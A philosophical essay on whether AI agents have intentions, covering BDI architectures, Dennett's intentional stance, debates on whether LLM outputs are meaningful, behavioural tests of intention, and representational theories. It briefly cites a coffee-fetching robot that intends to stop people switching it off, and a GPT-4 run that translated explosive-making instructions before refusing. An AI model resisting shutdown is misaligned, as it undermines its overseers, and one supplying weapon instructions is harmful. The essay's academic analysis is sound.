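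The pain need not be a persistent goal. If the patient learns on the way that the dentist has a new anaesthetic, he immediately drops pain as a goal, although he hasn't felt any and doesn't think it has become impossible. He keeps the goal of having the tooth filled, which was therefore persistent.

But this makes the answer depend on what the patient happens to learn. If nobody mentions an anaesthetic, he expects pain until the drill starts, and never drops the goal before believing he has achieved it. Taken literally, the definition seems to imply that he had a persistent goal of being hurt. Bratman's three roles work better here because they also concern what he *would* do. He does nothing to make sure the filling hurts, and if it doesn't, he won't ask the dentist to try again.

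### The belief-desire-intention loop

Cohen and Levesque defined intention in terms of goals and beliefs. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) instead gave intention equal status with belief and desire, and the architecture is named after the initials of the three. Their later paper *BDI Agents* (1995) described how to turn it into software. Its main example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, which ran up to seventy or eighty small programs at once, including one for each arriving aircraft.

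The wind may change while such a system is still working out the best landing order. The system would spend its time calculating instead of directing aircraft if it started again at every change, but it might persist with an order that no longer worked if it ignored them all. Rao and Georgeff therefore had the system store its chosen course of action and reconsider it only sometimes. They called this stored choice the system's intentions, its information about the world its beliefs, and its objectives its desires. For now, we can treat these terms as names for parts of a program.

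The program repeats the same loop. Suppose someone had written the payroll agent in this way, without a language model. The user's request arrives as an event, and the program records in its beliefs that two tests are failing. It then generates options from a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Each plan specifies its trigger, the conditions under which it can run and its steps. The three options here are to change the payroll program to work around the fault, repair the date library, or weaken the failing tests.

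Next the program filters the options against its existing intentions. Rao and Georgeff require any new intention to be compatible with the rest, while Bratman and his colleagues use a separate filter. If the program already has an intention to leave the tests as they are, it discards the third option without weighing it. It deliberates over the other two and picks the workaround because other programs share the date library. It commits to the workaround by storing it among its intentions, as a means to getting the tests to pass. Then it acts one step at a time, editing a file and running the tests.

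One test still fails, and the log shows that the library's leap-year rule is the cause. The program updates its beliefs and drops the workaround as impossible. It still intends to get the tests to pass but no longer has a means, so the next time through the loop it looks for another and adopts the repair. When the tests pass, it drops both intentions because it has achieved them. Nothing in the loop would then lead it to rename a dozen functions.

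How firmly the agent holds to its plan depends on the kind of commitment its designers choose. Suppose that, halfway through the repair, the user says the company is abandoning the payroll program and no longer cares about the tests. A "blindly committed" agent rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments, so it keeps going. A "single-minded" agent lets changes in its beliefs override its commitments, but not changes in its desires. It also keeps going, because the tests haven't passed and still could. An "open-minded" agent lets changes in either override its commitments, so it stops. Rao and Georgeff did not think any one of these was right for every purpose. The part of OASIS that ordered the landings was single-minded. Even if the wind changed and a better order was available, it kept to its schedule until it believed either that all the aircraft had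 landed or that the next one had no chance of arriving at its assigned time.

Bratman and his colleagues added a mechanism that can override the filter. If a search turns up the other team's report, the override can send the option of leaving the library alone back for deliberation, even though it conflicts with the plan. The override doesn't itself change the plan. If the designers have made it sensitive only to failing tests, the program will carry on despite the report, even though brief deliberation would have led it to change the plan. Bratman and his colleagues accept some mistakes of this kind, because a program that deliberated about every surprise would lose the benefit of planning.

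Cariani explains why no design can eliminate the mistakes. The override has to take much less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time, and such a quick check can't always predict the result of a careful one. He proposes that an agent reconsider its plan whenever a conflicting option looks valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. For instance, a coding agent could count the programs that depend on a file before changing it.

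### Does a data structure called "intention" contain one?

In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock writes that BDI architectures "endow agents with beliefs, desires (goals), and intentions". A functionalist can accept this literally, because functionalists classify mental states by the job they do, much as anything that catches mice in the right way is a mousetrap, whether it is made of wood or plastic. The stored item "repair the date library" gives the program problems to solve, excludes conflicting options, survives from one pass of the loop to the next and leads to another attempt after a failure. If that is the job of an intention in a person, the program has intentions, even if they are very simple.

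A sceptic will reply that calling part of a program an "intention" doesn't make it one. The program would run exactly as before if a programmer renamed that part "register 17", and changing a column heading in a shopping app can't make the app intend to buy butter. Rao and Georgeff would have agreed about the label. They say that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not contain a separate data structure for each, and they recommend separate structures mainly because these make the software easier to build, check and explain. In their practical version, an intention is just a stack of plans, each waiting for the one above it to finish.

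The functionalist can agree as well, since changing the label doesn't change the functional role. A more serious problem is that this role, described so loosely, is extremely common. Almost any program suspends one procedure while it runs another and then returns to the first. If this were enough for having an end and a means, a spreadsheet would have intentions whenever it calculated a subtotal in order to calculate a total.

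Bratman's norms require more than this. A program can avoid inconsistent plans by never storing more than one, but an agent that keeps its plans consistent has to detect conflicts between plans that nobody had thought to compare. It also has to notice when a plan lacks a necessary step and find one, rather than follow a script in which a programmer has supplied every step. And it has to keep to a plan despite trivial distractions but reconsider it when it learns something important. The BDI payroll program does some of this, within the limits of its plan library.

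A present-day coding agent has no such library, and often its only explicit plan is a to-do list in a text file. We could test the list against the norms. Suppose it contains the line "leave the date library unchanged until Friday", and on Wednesday the user asks for a fix that requires changing the library. The agent might wait, point out the conflict, or decide that the new request matters more and delete the line. Any of these would be some evidence that the line was acting as a commitment. If the agent changed the library and left the line where it was, the list would look less like a plan it was committed to. Researchers have begun to score language models on signs of this kind. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, warns that a model may reason fluently without maintaining durable commitments. The paper also argues that a system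 can have memory, tools and a planner and still not be an agent, because agency depends on how such parts are organised.

Bratman's requirements are also standards that an agent can fail to meet. A woman who realises she has promised to be in two places at once has made a mistake, and she can see that she has to change something. When an ordinary program stores two incompatible plans, we usually call it a bug and blame the programmer. The case for intentions in a machine is stronger if the system itself treats the conflict as a mistake to correct. Bratman later connected the norms of planning with self-governance, which involves much more than keeping consistent records.

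A system might also fall short of the norms because it doesn't need plans. As Cariani notes, an agent that can deliberate easily enough can start afresh at every step. A chess program can choose a strong move each turn by searching from the current position. Its moves may look like the stages of a plan even though it never stored one. A coding agent is harder to classify, because the text its language model works from at each step includes any plan it has written. We could remove the line "repair the date library" from its list halfway through the job and see whether it continues the repair. If it stopped, the line had been keeping it on the task. If it carried on, it might be committed to the repair in some other way, or it might have worked out again from the failing test that the library needed fixing.

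## Inferring intentions from behaviour

Interpretivists hold that to have an intention is to behave in ways that we can best explain by ascribing one. On this view, a coding agent intends to repair a library if supposing that it does lets us predict its behaviour across a wide range of circumstances. They therefore think it matters less than it seems whether the agent is committed to the repair or keeps working out afresh that the library needs one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this view, and philosophers who apply it to language models have reached quite different conclusions.

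### Three ways of predicting behaviour

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains the three strategies, or "stances", that Dennett distinguished. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics to predict what a thing will do, which in practice works only for fairly simple things. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do. We can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. Evolution counts as a designer here, so we can also predict that a heart will pump.

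When we take the intentional stance towards something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we predict that it will do whatever makes sense in light of them. A dehydrated animal that can see a pool will probably walk towards it, unless it believes there is a predator nearby. We can't predict its exact route or speed this way, but we couldn't predict the walk at all from the physics of its cells.

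Most people would accept this as a useful shortcut. Dennett went further and claimed that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On his view, no additional fact hidden inside the system makes the belief real. He still thought beliefs were objective, because the pattern in the behaviour is there whether or not anyone notices it.

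*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives a rough standard for when an explanation in terms of intentions is good enough. It should be simpler than its rivals and still make accurate predictions about many situations, including ones that never arise. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because it is just as simple and predicts more. But when a woman buys a coffee, an explanation in terms of her cells would be far more complicated than "she wanted a coffee" and hardly more accurate.

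### The thermostat

Being able to predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it seems too weak a test of whether it has them. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 18, and correctly predict that it will turn on the heating, but few people think a thermostat really believes or wants anything.

Dennett replied by accepting the ascription but limiting its content. A thermostat can't tell a room from a fish tank, so we shouldn't credit it with beliefs about rooms, boilers or temperatures. At most it believes that something is too something. He also thought we should take the intentional stance only when it gives us predictions that we couldn't feasibly get from the physical or design stance. And he challenged anyone who calls the thermostat's belief a mere metaphor to say where real belief begins, because he thought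 any line would be arbitrary.

The last argument is the weakest. Some men are bald and others aren't, although no exact number of hairs separates them. The rule about feasible predictions is more helpful, because anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can already predict what it will do. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made a similar point in a passage that Lederman and Mahowald quote. He thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat but more useful to ascribe them to machines whose workings we can't see.

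Under this rule, a coding agent would lose its intentions if an engineer found a quick way to predict it from its weights, because she would no longer need to ascribe intentions to it. It seems odd that the agent could lose them because she had learned something. An interpretivist can reply that the pattern would still be there and that she would merely have another way of predicting the same behaviour. But the thermostat's pattern is still there too, so this reply again implies that the thermostat has a very thin belief.

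### What a chatbot wants

Frankish applies the intentional stance to conversation. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered correctly that it was in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to see the town where he married. The model's answers all fitted. Frankish thinks we could have predicted them only by ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. (In another trial it said Paris, so the prediction is far from perfect.)

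To act intentionally, the model must also want something. People usually speak because they want to inform, warn or persuade someone. Frankish argues that a language model wants none of these things. Under the intentional stance, we ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a model has no needs that talking to us would serve. It does not have to feed itself, reproduce or win anyone's cooperation.

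Frankish instead ascribes to ChatGPT a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and has to produce a reply that would count as cooperative in a human conversation, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He models this on a chess computer. To play against one, we have to consider whether it wants to capture our bishop, but we have no reason to think it plays for fun or glory, so we simply say that it wants to play chess. On this account, ChatGPT's reply about where Balzac was married was a move in a game rather than a case of telling Frankish something.

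Frankish ascribes a desire to the chess computer, which has no needs either, so his argument from needs isn't enough to exclude a desire to inform. His better argument, from parsimony, is that the desire to play the game alone already predicts everything the model writes. But a desire to inform people would lead to nearly the same replies as a desire to play a game whose rules require informative replies. Frankish himself suspects that beliefs about Balzac and beliefs about the *sentence* "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" may be two ways of describing one pattern. The same could be true of the two desires.

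To tell them apart, we would need a case where they lead to different behaviour. Suppose a model with access to email finds out, after a conversation has ended, that the user misread its answer. If it wants to inform the user, it has a reason to send a correction, but if it only wants to play the chat game, it doesn't, because nobody has sent it anything to reply to.

Frankish argues that we shouldn't treat people as mere players of the chat game, because they do much besides talk. A neighbour who warns you about ice on the path may also put down salt. Coding agents fall between chatbots and people, because their text also changes files. We could count tool calls as moves in the game, but to predict that the payroll agent will try again after a failed edit, we would still have to ascribe to it a desire for the tests to pass. Frankish allows a model to have such desires as means to playing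 the game. So even on his account, the agent could intend to get the tests to pass as a subgoal, with playing the game as its only final goal.

### A name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald began by defending bibliotechnism, a view on which language models have no intentions and are a technology for passing on what people have written, like a library or a printing press. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare because the original was, and it would be even if the page had blown into a faulty copier. They call this kind of meaning derivative, and it requires no intentions in the copier.

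Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can explain these. They imagine a simple program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name from its data. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence is new and false, but it still means something because its words and structure come from existing text. A language model takes far more from the text it is trained on. If that text is intelligible, the model reliably produces intelligible text, and it would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

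They found that names a model invents are a harder case. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever called him that, so the model could not have inherited the reference from its training text.

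A bibliotechnist could look for some other person whose intentions give the name its reference:

- The people who rated the model's answers in training might have supplied it, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the task about as well.
- The model's makers might have intended its words to refer, much as a thermometer's maker intends it to show temperatures that nobody has yet thought of. But a second team could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and its words would seem to refer just as well.
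- The user might intend the name to refer to whomever the facts fit. But a program could have produced the same prompt by chance.
- The reader's understanding might be enough. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply, but a reader can also understand a sentence that the wind has made in sand, and they think such a sentence means nothing.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that it is simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This would explain both what it wrote and how it would answer further questions about her. If interpretivism is true, such a good explanation is direct evidence that the model has the intention. They add that anyone who gives interpretivism some chance of being true should therefore become more confident that models have intentions. The size of the increase depends on that chance. If someone gives interpretivism a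 one in five chance and is sure that models lack intentions on every other theory, this argument can't raise their confidence that models have intentions above one in five.

It is also unclear whether the intention is the best explanation. Intending something involves settling on it, so if the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre, it should have settled on him by the time it wrote the name. But the facts came out one by one, and several of them also fit Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was executed on the same day. Researchers could stop the model just after it writes the name and have it continue from there a hundred times. If nearly all the continuations described Robespierre, ascribing the intention would have predicted the model's behaviour well. If some described Napoleon and others Cleopatra, the name would have come to refer to a particular person only as the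 model kept writing. A newer model might first choose the person in its reasoning trace, in which case the researchers should stop it before it does so. Lederman and Mahowald offer the example to introduce the problem, and they say that much more work is needed to find out how reliable the behaviour is.

### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept that we need intentions to explain how words refer, but draw the opposite conclusion. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models' words mean nothing because the models don't have such intentions.

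Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she has seen an animal. Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that she is referring to it as such. It still seems that she has said something false, so her own intention must have fixed what "bat" meant. They then generalise that any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and that the speaker's attitudes connect it to one of them. These attitudes needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

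The example shows that a speaker's intention can determine which of a word's existing meanings applies, but not that a word has no meaning without such an intention. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise because they think meaning is a "low bar", which words can clear without any mental states behind them. They point out that even people's words can differ from what they had in mind. Someone who says "turn left" while thinking of the right-hand turn has still said "left". *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reaches a similar view from two existing theories. In one, a name's meaning depends partly on a community's practice of using it, and in the other, a word's meaning depends on its history of being reproduced. But the paper says it is somewhat plausible that certain words require intentions,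 particularly words like "this" or "she" that depend on context. The first premise is therefore much stronger for "she was wearing her glasses" than for "Madrid is the capital of Spain".

The second premise matters more here, because it is about what models intend. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that breaking text into tokens loses information the model would need. The letters "bat" get the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about caves or cricket. But this is true only of the model's input. Each layer then combines a token's vector with information from the tokens around it, so the vectors for "bat" in the two texts soon differ. This removes one reason for denying that the model can mean the animal in one text and the equipment in the other, though it doesn't prove that the model does.

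They also argue that since models are trained to predict tokens, they can only intend to predict tokens. This looks like an instance of the redescription fallacy, which is inferring the limits of what a network can do from how it learned. Ascribing only this intention is also a poor choice for an interpretivist because, as Frankish points out, we couldn't predict anything from a desire to predict the next word without also ascribing enormously detailed beliefs about word sequences.

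Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most interesting argument is about an imaginary language, English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If people had written the same texts in English*, a model trained on them would have the same weights. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model is sensitive to the statistics of the text but not to whether it is intelligible. But a photocopier would also print the same page whichever language it was in, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. They answer that the copier preserves a text that an author meant, while a language model assembles a new one. Their disagreement with Lederman and Mahowald is therefore about how much a machine can rearrange people's words before the meaning is lost.

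If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, we supply the meaning ourselves when we read a chatbot's answer, as we might with an ant's trail that happened to form a sentence. They call this "ersatz" meaning and think it explains why chatbots are still useful. This account is harder to apply to a coding agent, because when the payroll agent's tool call names a file, the harness opens that file however anyone interprets the name. The agent therefore has a connection to the file that doesn't depend on its training text, although a connection is not yet an intention. If Stone and Stojnić are right, we can't infer intentions from meaningful words either, because the words would be meaningful without intentions.

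### Would it still have done it?

We can also look for intentions without relying on words, by finding out which outcomes an action depends on. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define the intention *with which* an agent acts, or its reason for choosing that action. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good if the outcome were guaranteed under it. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

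Suppose the payroll agent assigns a value of 10 to passing the tests, −2 to rewriting the date library, and 0 to everything else. If it leaves the library alone, the tests fail. If it rewrites the library, the tests pass and the other team's report breaks.

| | Rewrite the library | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 |
| Tests certain to pass anyway | 8 | 10 |
| Report certain to break anyway | 8 | 0 |

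As things stand, the agent rewrites the library. If the tests were certain to pass anyway, it would do better to leave the library alone, by 10 to 8, so it intends to get the tests to pass. If the report were certain to break anyway, it would still do the rewrite, by 8 to 0, so the breakage is a side effect. In general, the condition is

value of the action ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome fixed as the action would have made it

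where "value" means expected value if the results are uncertain. For the tests this gives 8 ≤ 10, which is true, and for the report 8 ≤ 0, which is false.

The breakage would still be a side effect if the agent minded it. If a broken report reduced the value of an outcome by 3, the rewrite would be worth 5 and leaving the library alone with the report broken anyway would be worth −3, so the agent would still choose the rewrite. The definition also matches Bratman's view of the two bombers, since only the terror bomber would have no reason to fly if the children were going to die anyway.

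It also counts means as intended. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must get beans, work the espresso machine and stop people from switching the robot off in order to fetch coffee. The robot could skip any step whose outcome was guaranteed, so it intends all three outcomes. The payroll agent likewise intends to correct the leap-year rule if that is how the rewrite makes the tests pass.

### Several reasons at once

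Ward and colleagues built on a definition from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). In an example from that paper, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. In the first version, Louis gains 100 if Rufus dies and nothing if Sibella does. He would plant the bomb even if it made no difference to Sibella, so he intends to kill only Rufus.

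In the second version, each death is worth 50 to Louis. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb, because he would gain 50 from Sibella's death. The same is true if Sibella were certain to die. So if we fix one outcome at a time, he seems to intend neither death, which is absurd. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by fixing outcomes in groups. If both deaths were certain, the bomb would gain him nothing, so he intends both. The group must be the smallest one that removes his reason to plant the bomb, because otherwise we could add any side effect to it and count it as intended. Ward and colleagues adopt the same solution.

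The result also depends on what we compare the action with. Suppose the payroll agent also values a tidy library at 3, so the rewrite is now worth 11. It could instead put a workaround in the payroll program, which would also pass the tests and be worth 9, after subtracting 1 for making the change. Compared with doing nothing, the agent intends both to pass the tests and to tidy the library, because doing nothing would be as good as the rewrite only if both outcomes were guaranteed. Compared with the workaround, it intends only to tidy the library, since the workaround would have passed the tests too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and show that a man choosing a job can intend to earn money when we compare the job with unemployment, but not when we compare it with another job at the same pay. This dependence is not entirely arbitrary, because a user who asks "why did you rewrite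 the library?" may mean "instead of leaving it alone" or "instead of a small fix", and these questions can have different answers.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define when someone intends the action itself. The person must have had an alternative, and no alternative can have had a higher expected value. They argue that Davidson's climber did not intend to let go, because he had no other options when his hands slackened. But this doesn't explain why a nervous man has no options and a calm one does. The definition also has trouble with weakness of will. If the student who goes out expects more value from staying in, the definition implies that she doesn't intend to go out, yet she plainly does.

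Ward and colleagues object to a different part of the earlier account, its definition of intending a particular outcome. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and earns more the longer a user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the algorithm but not one it can cause. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues avoid this by counting an outcome as intended only in situations where the algorithm's choice makes a difference. Both definitions give a yes or no answer, whereas *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measuring intention in degrees.

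### The banana test

We usually don't know what an AI system values, or whether it values anything. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition based only on behaviour, under which a system intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome fixed. They prove that the two definitions agree for any agent that makes the best choice whatever outcomes we fix and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

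They first apply this to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of one of these agents, it still ran to the far right, so getting the coin can't have been a sufficient reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places would have behaved much the same on the original levels, but it changed its route when the coin was moved, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

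They then tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They instructed it to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user suggested an apple. In another run, they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" and "banana", but not "apple".

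Other results are harder to interpret. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help. But a player of Frankish's chat game would also change its answer, because telling someone to call an ambulance he has already called isn't informative. The test shows that the answer depended on whether help was coming, but not whether the model wanted the man to be safe or to give a fitting reply.

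In the strangest case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Another run could help test whether the prospect of teaching him affected its choice at all. If GPT-4 also refuses when the user says that he does *not* know how to make C-4, then naming the explosive probably caused the refusal, rather than his claim that he already knew how to make it.

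These were demonstrations, and a language model's answers vary between runs even when the prompt stays the same. A serious test of the payroll agent would need many runs. We could start some of them with the tests already passing, which is better than telling the agent that they will pass. If the agent rewrote the library in 80 out of 100 ordinary runs but in only 5 out of 100 runs where the tests already passed, passing the tests would be a large part of its reason. If it rewrote the library 80 times in both cases, passing the tests would probably not be its reason.

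### What the definition leaves out

The thermostat also passes this test. If we guarantee a warm room by lighting a fire, the thermostat stops turning on the heating, so by the behavioural definition it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may cover a very broad range of systems, but say it is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. This is close to Dennett's position, and it leaves us with the same choice between accepting very thin intentions and requiring something more.

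The definition doesn't require an agent to know what it is doing, whereas Anscombe would have required this practical knowledge. It also ignores where a goal came from. GPT-4 tried to get the user to say "banana" because the researchers told it to, but it would also pass the test if the aim had somehow been its own. The definition covers only outcomes that an agent *wants*, so it excludes harm that the agent merely foresees, which the law sometimes treats as intended.

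Perhaps the largest omission is commitment. Ward and colleagues say they are not defining intentions for the future, and their formal definition covers a single decision. Suppose the payroll agent decides on Monday to rewrite the library on Friday. On Wednesday there is no rewrite yet whose reasons we could test. We could look for signs that the agent is already planning around Friday, such as turning down a conflicting task. But if no such task comes up, an agent that has made the decision and one that hasn't may behave identically until Friday.

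## Whether an intention needs an internal representation

Interpretivists think an intention consists in a pattern of behaviour, so they can decide whether a coding agent intends something without examining its internal workings. Representational realists think an intention is a real internal state, so an agent that intends to get the payroll tests to pass must have a state that is about the tests passing and that guides what it does. The agent's behaviour may be excellent evidence of such a state, but a system could in principle behave the same way without one.

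### A goal and a table

Imagine two payroll agents that behave identically. The first stores the goal "all payroll tests pass", compares it with the latest test results and works out what to do next. The second stores no goal. It has an enormous table that lists, for every series of results the test harness could return, the tool call the first agent would make next. At each step, the second agent looks up the results so far and makes the listed call.

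An interpretivist seems committed to saying that both agents intend to get the tests to pass, since ascribing that intention predicts their behavior equally well. A realist can say that only the first does. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine, now called Blockhead, as a counterexample to the Turing test. It holds an intelligent conversation by searching a database of all possible exchanges for whatever the user types.

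The interpretivist can reply that nobody could build the table. If the harness can return any of a thousand results at each step and the job takes twenty steps, the table needs about 10⁶⁰ rows, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. A flexible system that fits inside a real computer has to work out many of its responses rather than look them up. This applies to language models. Millière and Buckner point out that these models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they also produce text that is not in their training data.

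This is a good reason to trust behaviour in practice. But it treats behaviour as evidence of how a system works inside, as the realist does. An interpretivist who thinks the inside doesn't matter has to accept that the table, if it existed, would have the intention.

### What makes a state a representation

Realists have to explain what makes an internal state represent the tests. Engineers often call any pattern of activity that varies with a network's input a "representation". Philosophers usually require more, and their main theories appeal to information, structure or function.

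On informational theories, a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke does about fire. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. Other definitions require only that the state make it more probable. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small separate program trained to read some fact from a network's internal activity. If a probe could detect from the payroll agent's activity alone whether the last test run had failed, that activity would carry the information.

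If representing something only meant carrying information about it, a representation could never be mistaken. Suppose flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee", and the frog makes no error when it snaps at a bee.

Structural theories model representation on maps. In a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, particular cells are most active in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. The connections between the cells therefore mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. On some models of navigation, a rat uses these connections to find a short route before it sets off. But Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such correspondences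 are easy to find, because almost any structure mirrors countless others if we pair up their parts in the right way. A correspondence makes something a representation only if the system exploits it, so that the system's success depends on how good the match is.

Function-based theories, also called teleosemantic theories, deal best with error. Toads have a brain state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Evolution preserved this state because it helped toads catch more flies, so responding to such objects is its function. When something else triggers the state, the toad misrepresents what is in front of it. A state's content thus depends on its function, which is determined by its history.

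### States that direct

These theories suit beliefs better than intentions. The agent has the goal of getting the tests to pass while the tests are still failing, so the goal can't carry the information that they pass. Zina Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that philosophers have neglected directive states because their favourite examples, such as fly detectors, all concern how the world is. (She is not the Ward whose team devised the banana test.)

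Some everyday representations direct people or animals. Ward's examples include blueprints, the footprints on the floor of an airport body scanner, and the markings on flowers that show insects where to land. But many things shape behaviour without representing anything. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen around the body, but they are not a command to the blood to distribute it. A nerve cell in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract without representing the instruction "contract". Ward calls such states triggers.

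In her view, a directive state differs from a trigger because it can bring about an outcome in more than one way. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or pick it from the garden, depending on the time and how much cash they have. A state in the part of the brain that prepares movements can likewise produce a grasp with different fingers or from a different starting position. The nerve cell in the spinal cord is a trigger because it can make the muscle contract in only one way.

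Ward therefore proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a *specific* causal contribution to an outcome and *could* do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means, roughly, that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. This excludes the brain states that keep a person balanced while she throws a ball. She couldn't throw without them, but they contribute to many other actions in the same way. "Could" means that the state counts even if it has always produced the same movement, as long as it would have produced a different one if, say, she had lost a finger.

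Ward argues that we should say a state represents grasping, and not just describe what it causes, because this content explains how an animal reliably achieves the same outcome in changing circumstances. If the state always led to the same movement, an ordinary causal explanation would be enough, and mentioning content would add nothing.

Suppose researchers found a state that stayed active in the payroll agent throughout the job. If it led the agent to rewrite the date library whatever the circumstances, it would be a trigger for rewriting. If it instead led the agent to rewrite the library in the ordinary case, find a workaround when the library was locked, and request access when the payroll program was locked too, it would be a good candidate for a state that represents the tests passing.

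Ward's account also seems to distinguish the two agents in the thought experiment. The second agent's table produces different tool calls in different circumstances, but each row produces only one call, and changing a row alters only that response. Changing the first agent's stored goal alters what all its responses are for, so only the stored goal makes a specific contribution to the outcome.

An ordinary thermostat can warm a room only by turning on the boiler, so it has a mere trigger. A thermostat that switched on an electric heater when the boiler failed would have two ways of warming the room, so Ward might have to say that it represents a warm room. This is less absurd than it sounds, because a directive representation need not be an intention. Ward also counts desires as directive representations, and a person can have a desire without settling what to do.

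A more serious problem is how finely we should distinguish behaviours. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if these count as two behaviours, the heart has representations after all. Ward suggests that which differences matter might depend on what we are trying to explain, but she admits that a state would then be a representation only relative to an explanation. This would be a large concession for a realist, since whether the payroll agent had an intention would depend partly on our interests. Ward also suggests counting two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them as different, but she leaves open whether this can be worked out without circularity.

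Some philosophers would accept the concession. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan argues that even Nicholas Shea's carefully naturalistic theory of representation yields definite contents only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. She thinks this is harmless because explanations in cognitive science don't strictly need content.

### Searle and borrowed meaning

The American philosopher John Searle thought that a computer's states, like a blueprint, represent something only because people can interpret them. He distinguished intrinsic intentionality, which a state has regardless of how anyone interprets it, from derived intentionality, which depends on interpretation or use. Thirst is intrinsically directed at drinking. The French sentence for "I am thirsty" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way. When we say that a dry lawn is thirsty, we are speaking as if it had a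 state with intrinsic intentionality.

Searle argued in 1980 that running a program cannot by itself give a machine intrinsic intentionality. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that make sense to them. The man understands none of it, so Searle concluded that a computer would not understand Chinese just by following such rules.

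If he was right, the line "all payroll tests pass" in an agent's plan is about payroll only as a shopping list is about butter, and any real intention belongs to the user. A realist can accept this for the line in the plan but deny it for the states of the network that reads it. William Ramsey, whose work Ward builds on, wanted to explain how a brain state could represent something without anything else in the brain consciously interpreting it. A theory that explained this for brains might apply to networks too, though for function-based theories that depends on where a network's states get their functions.

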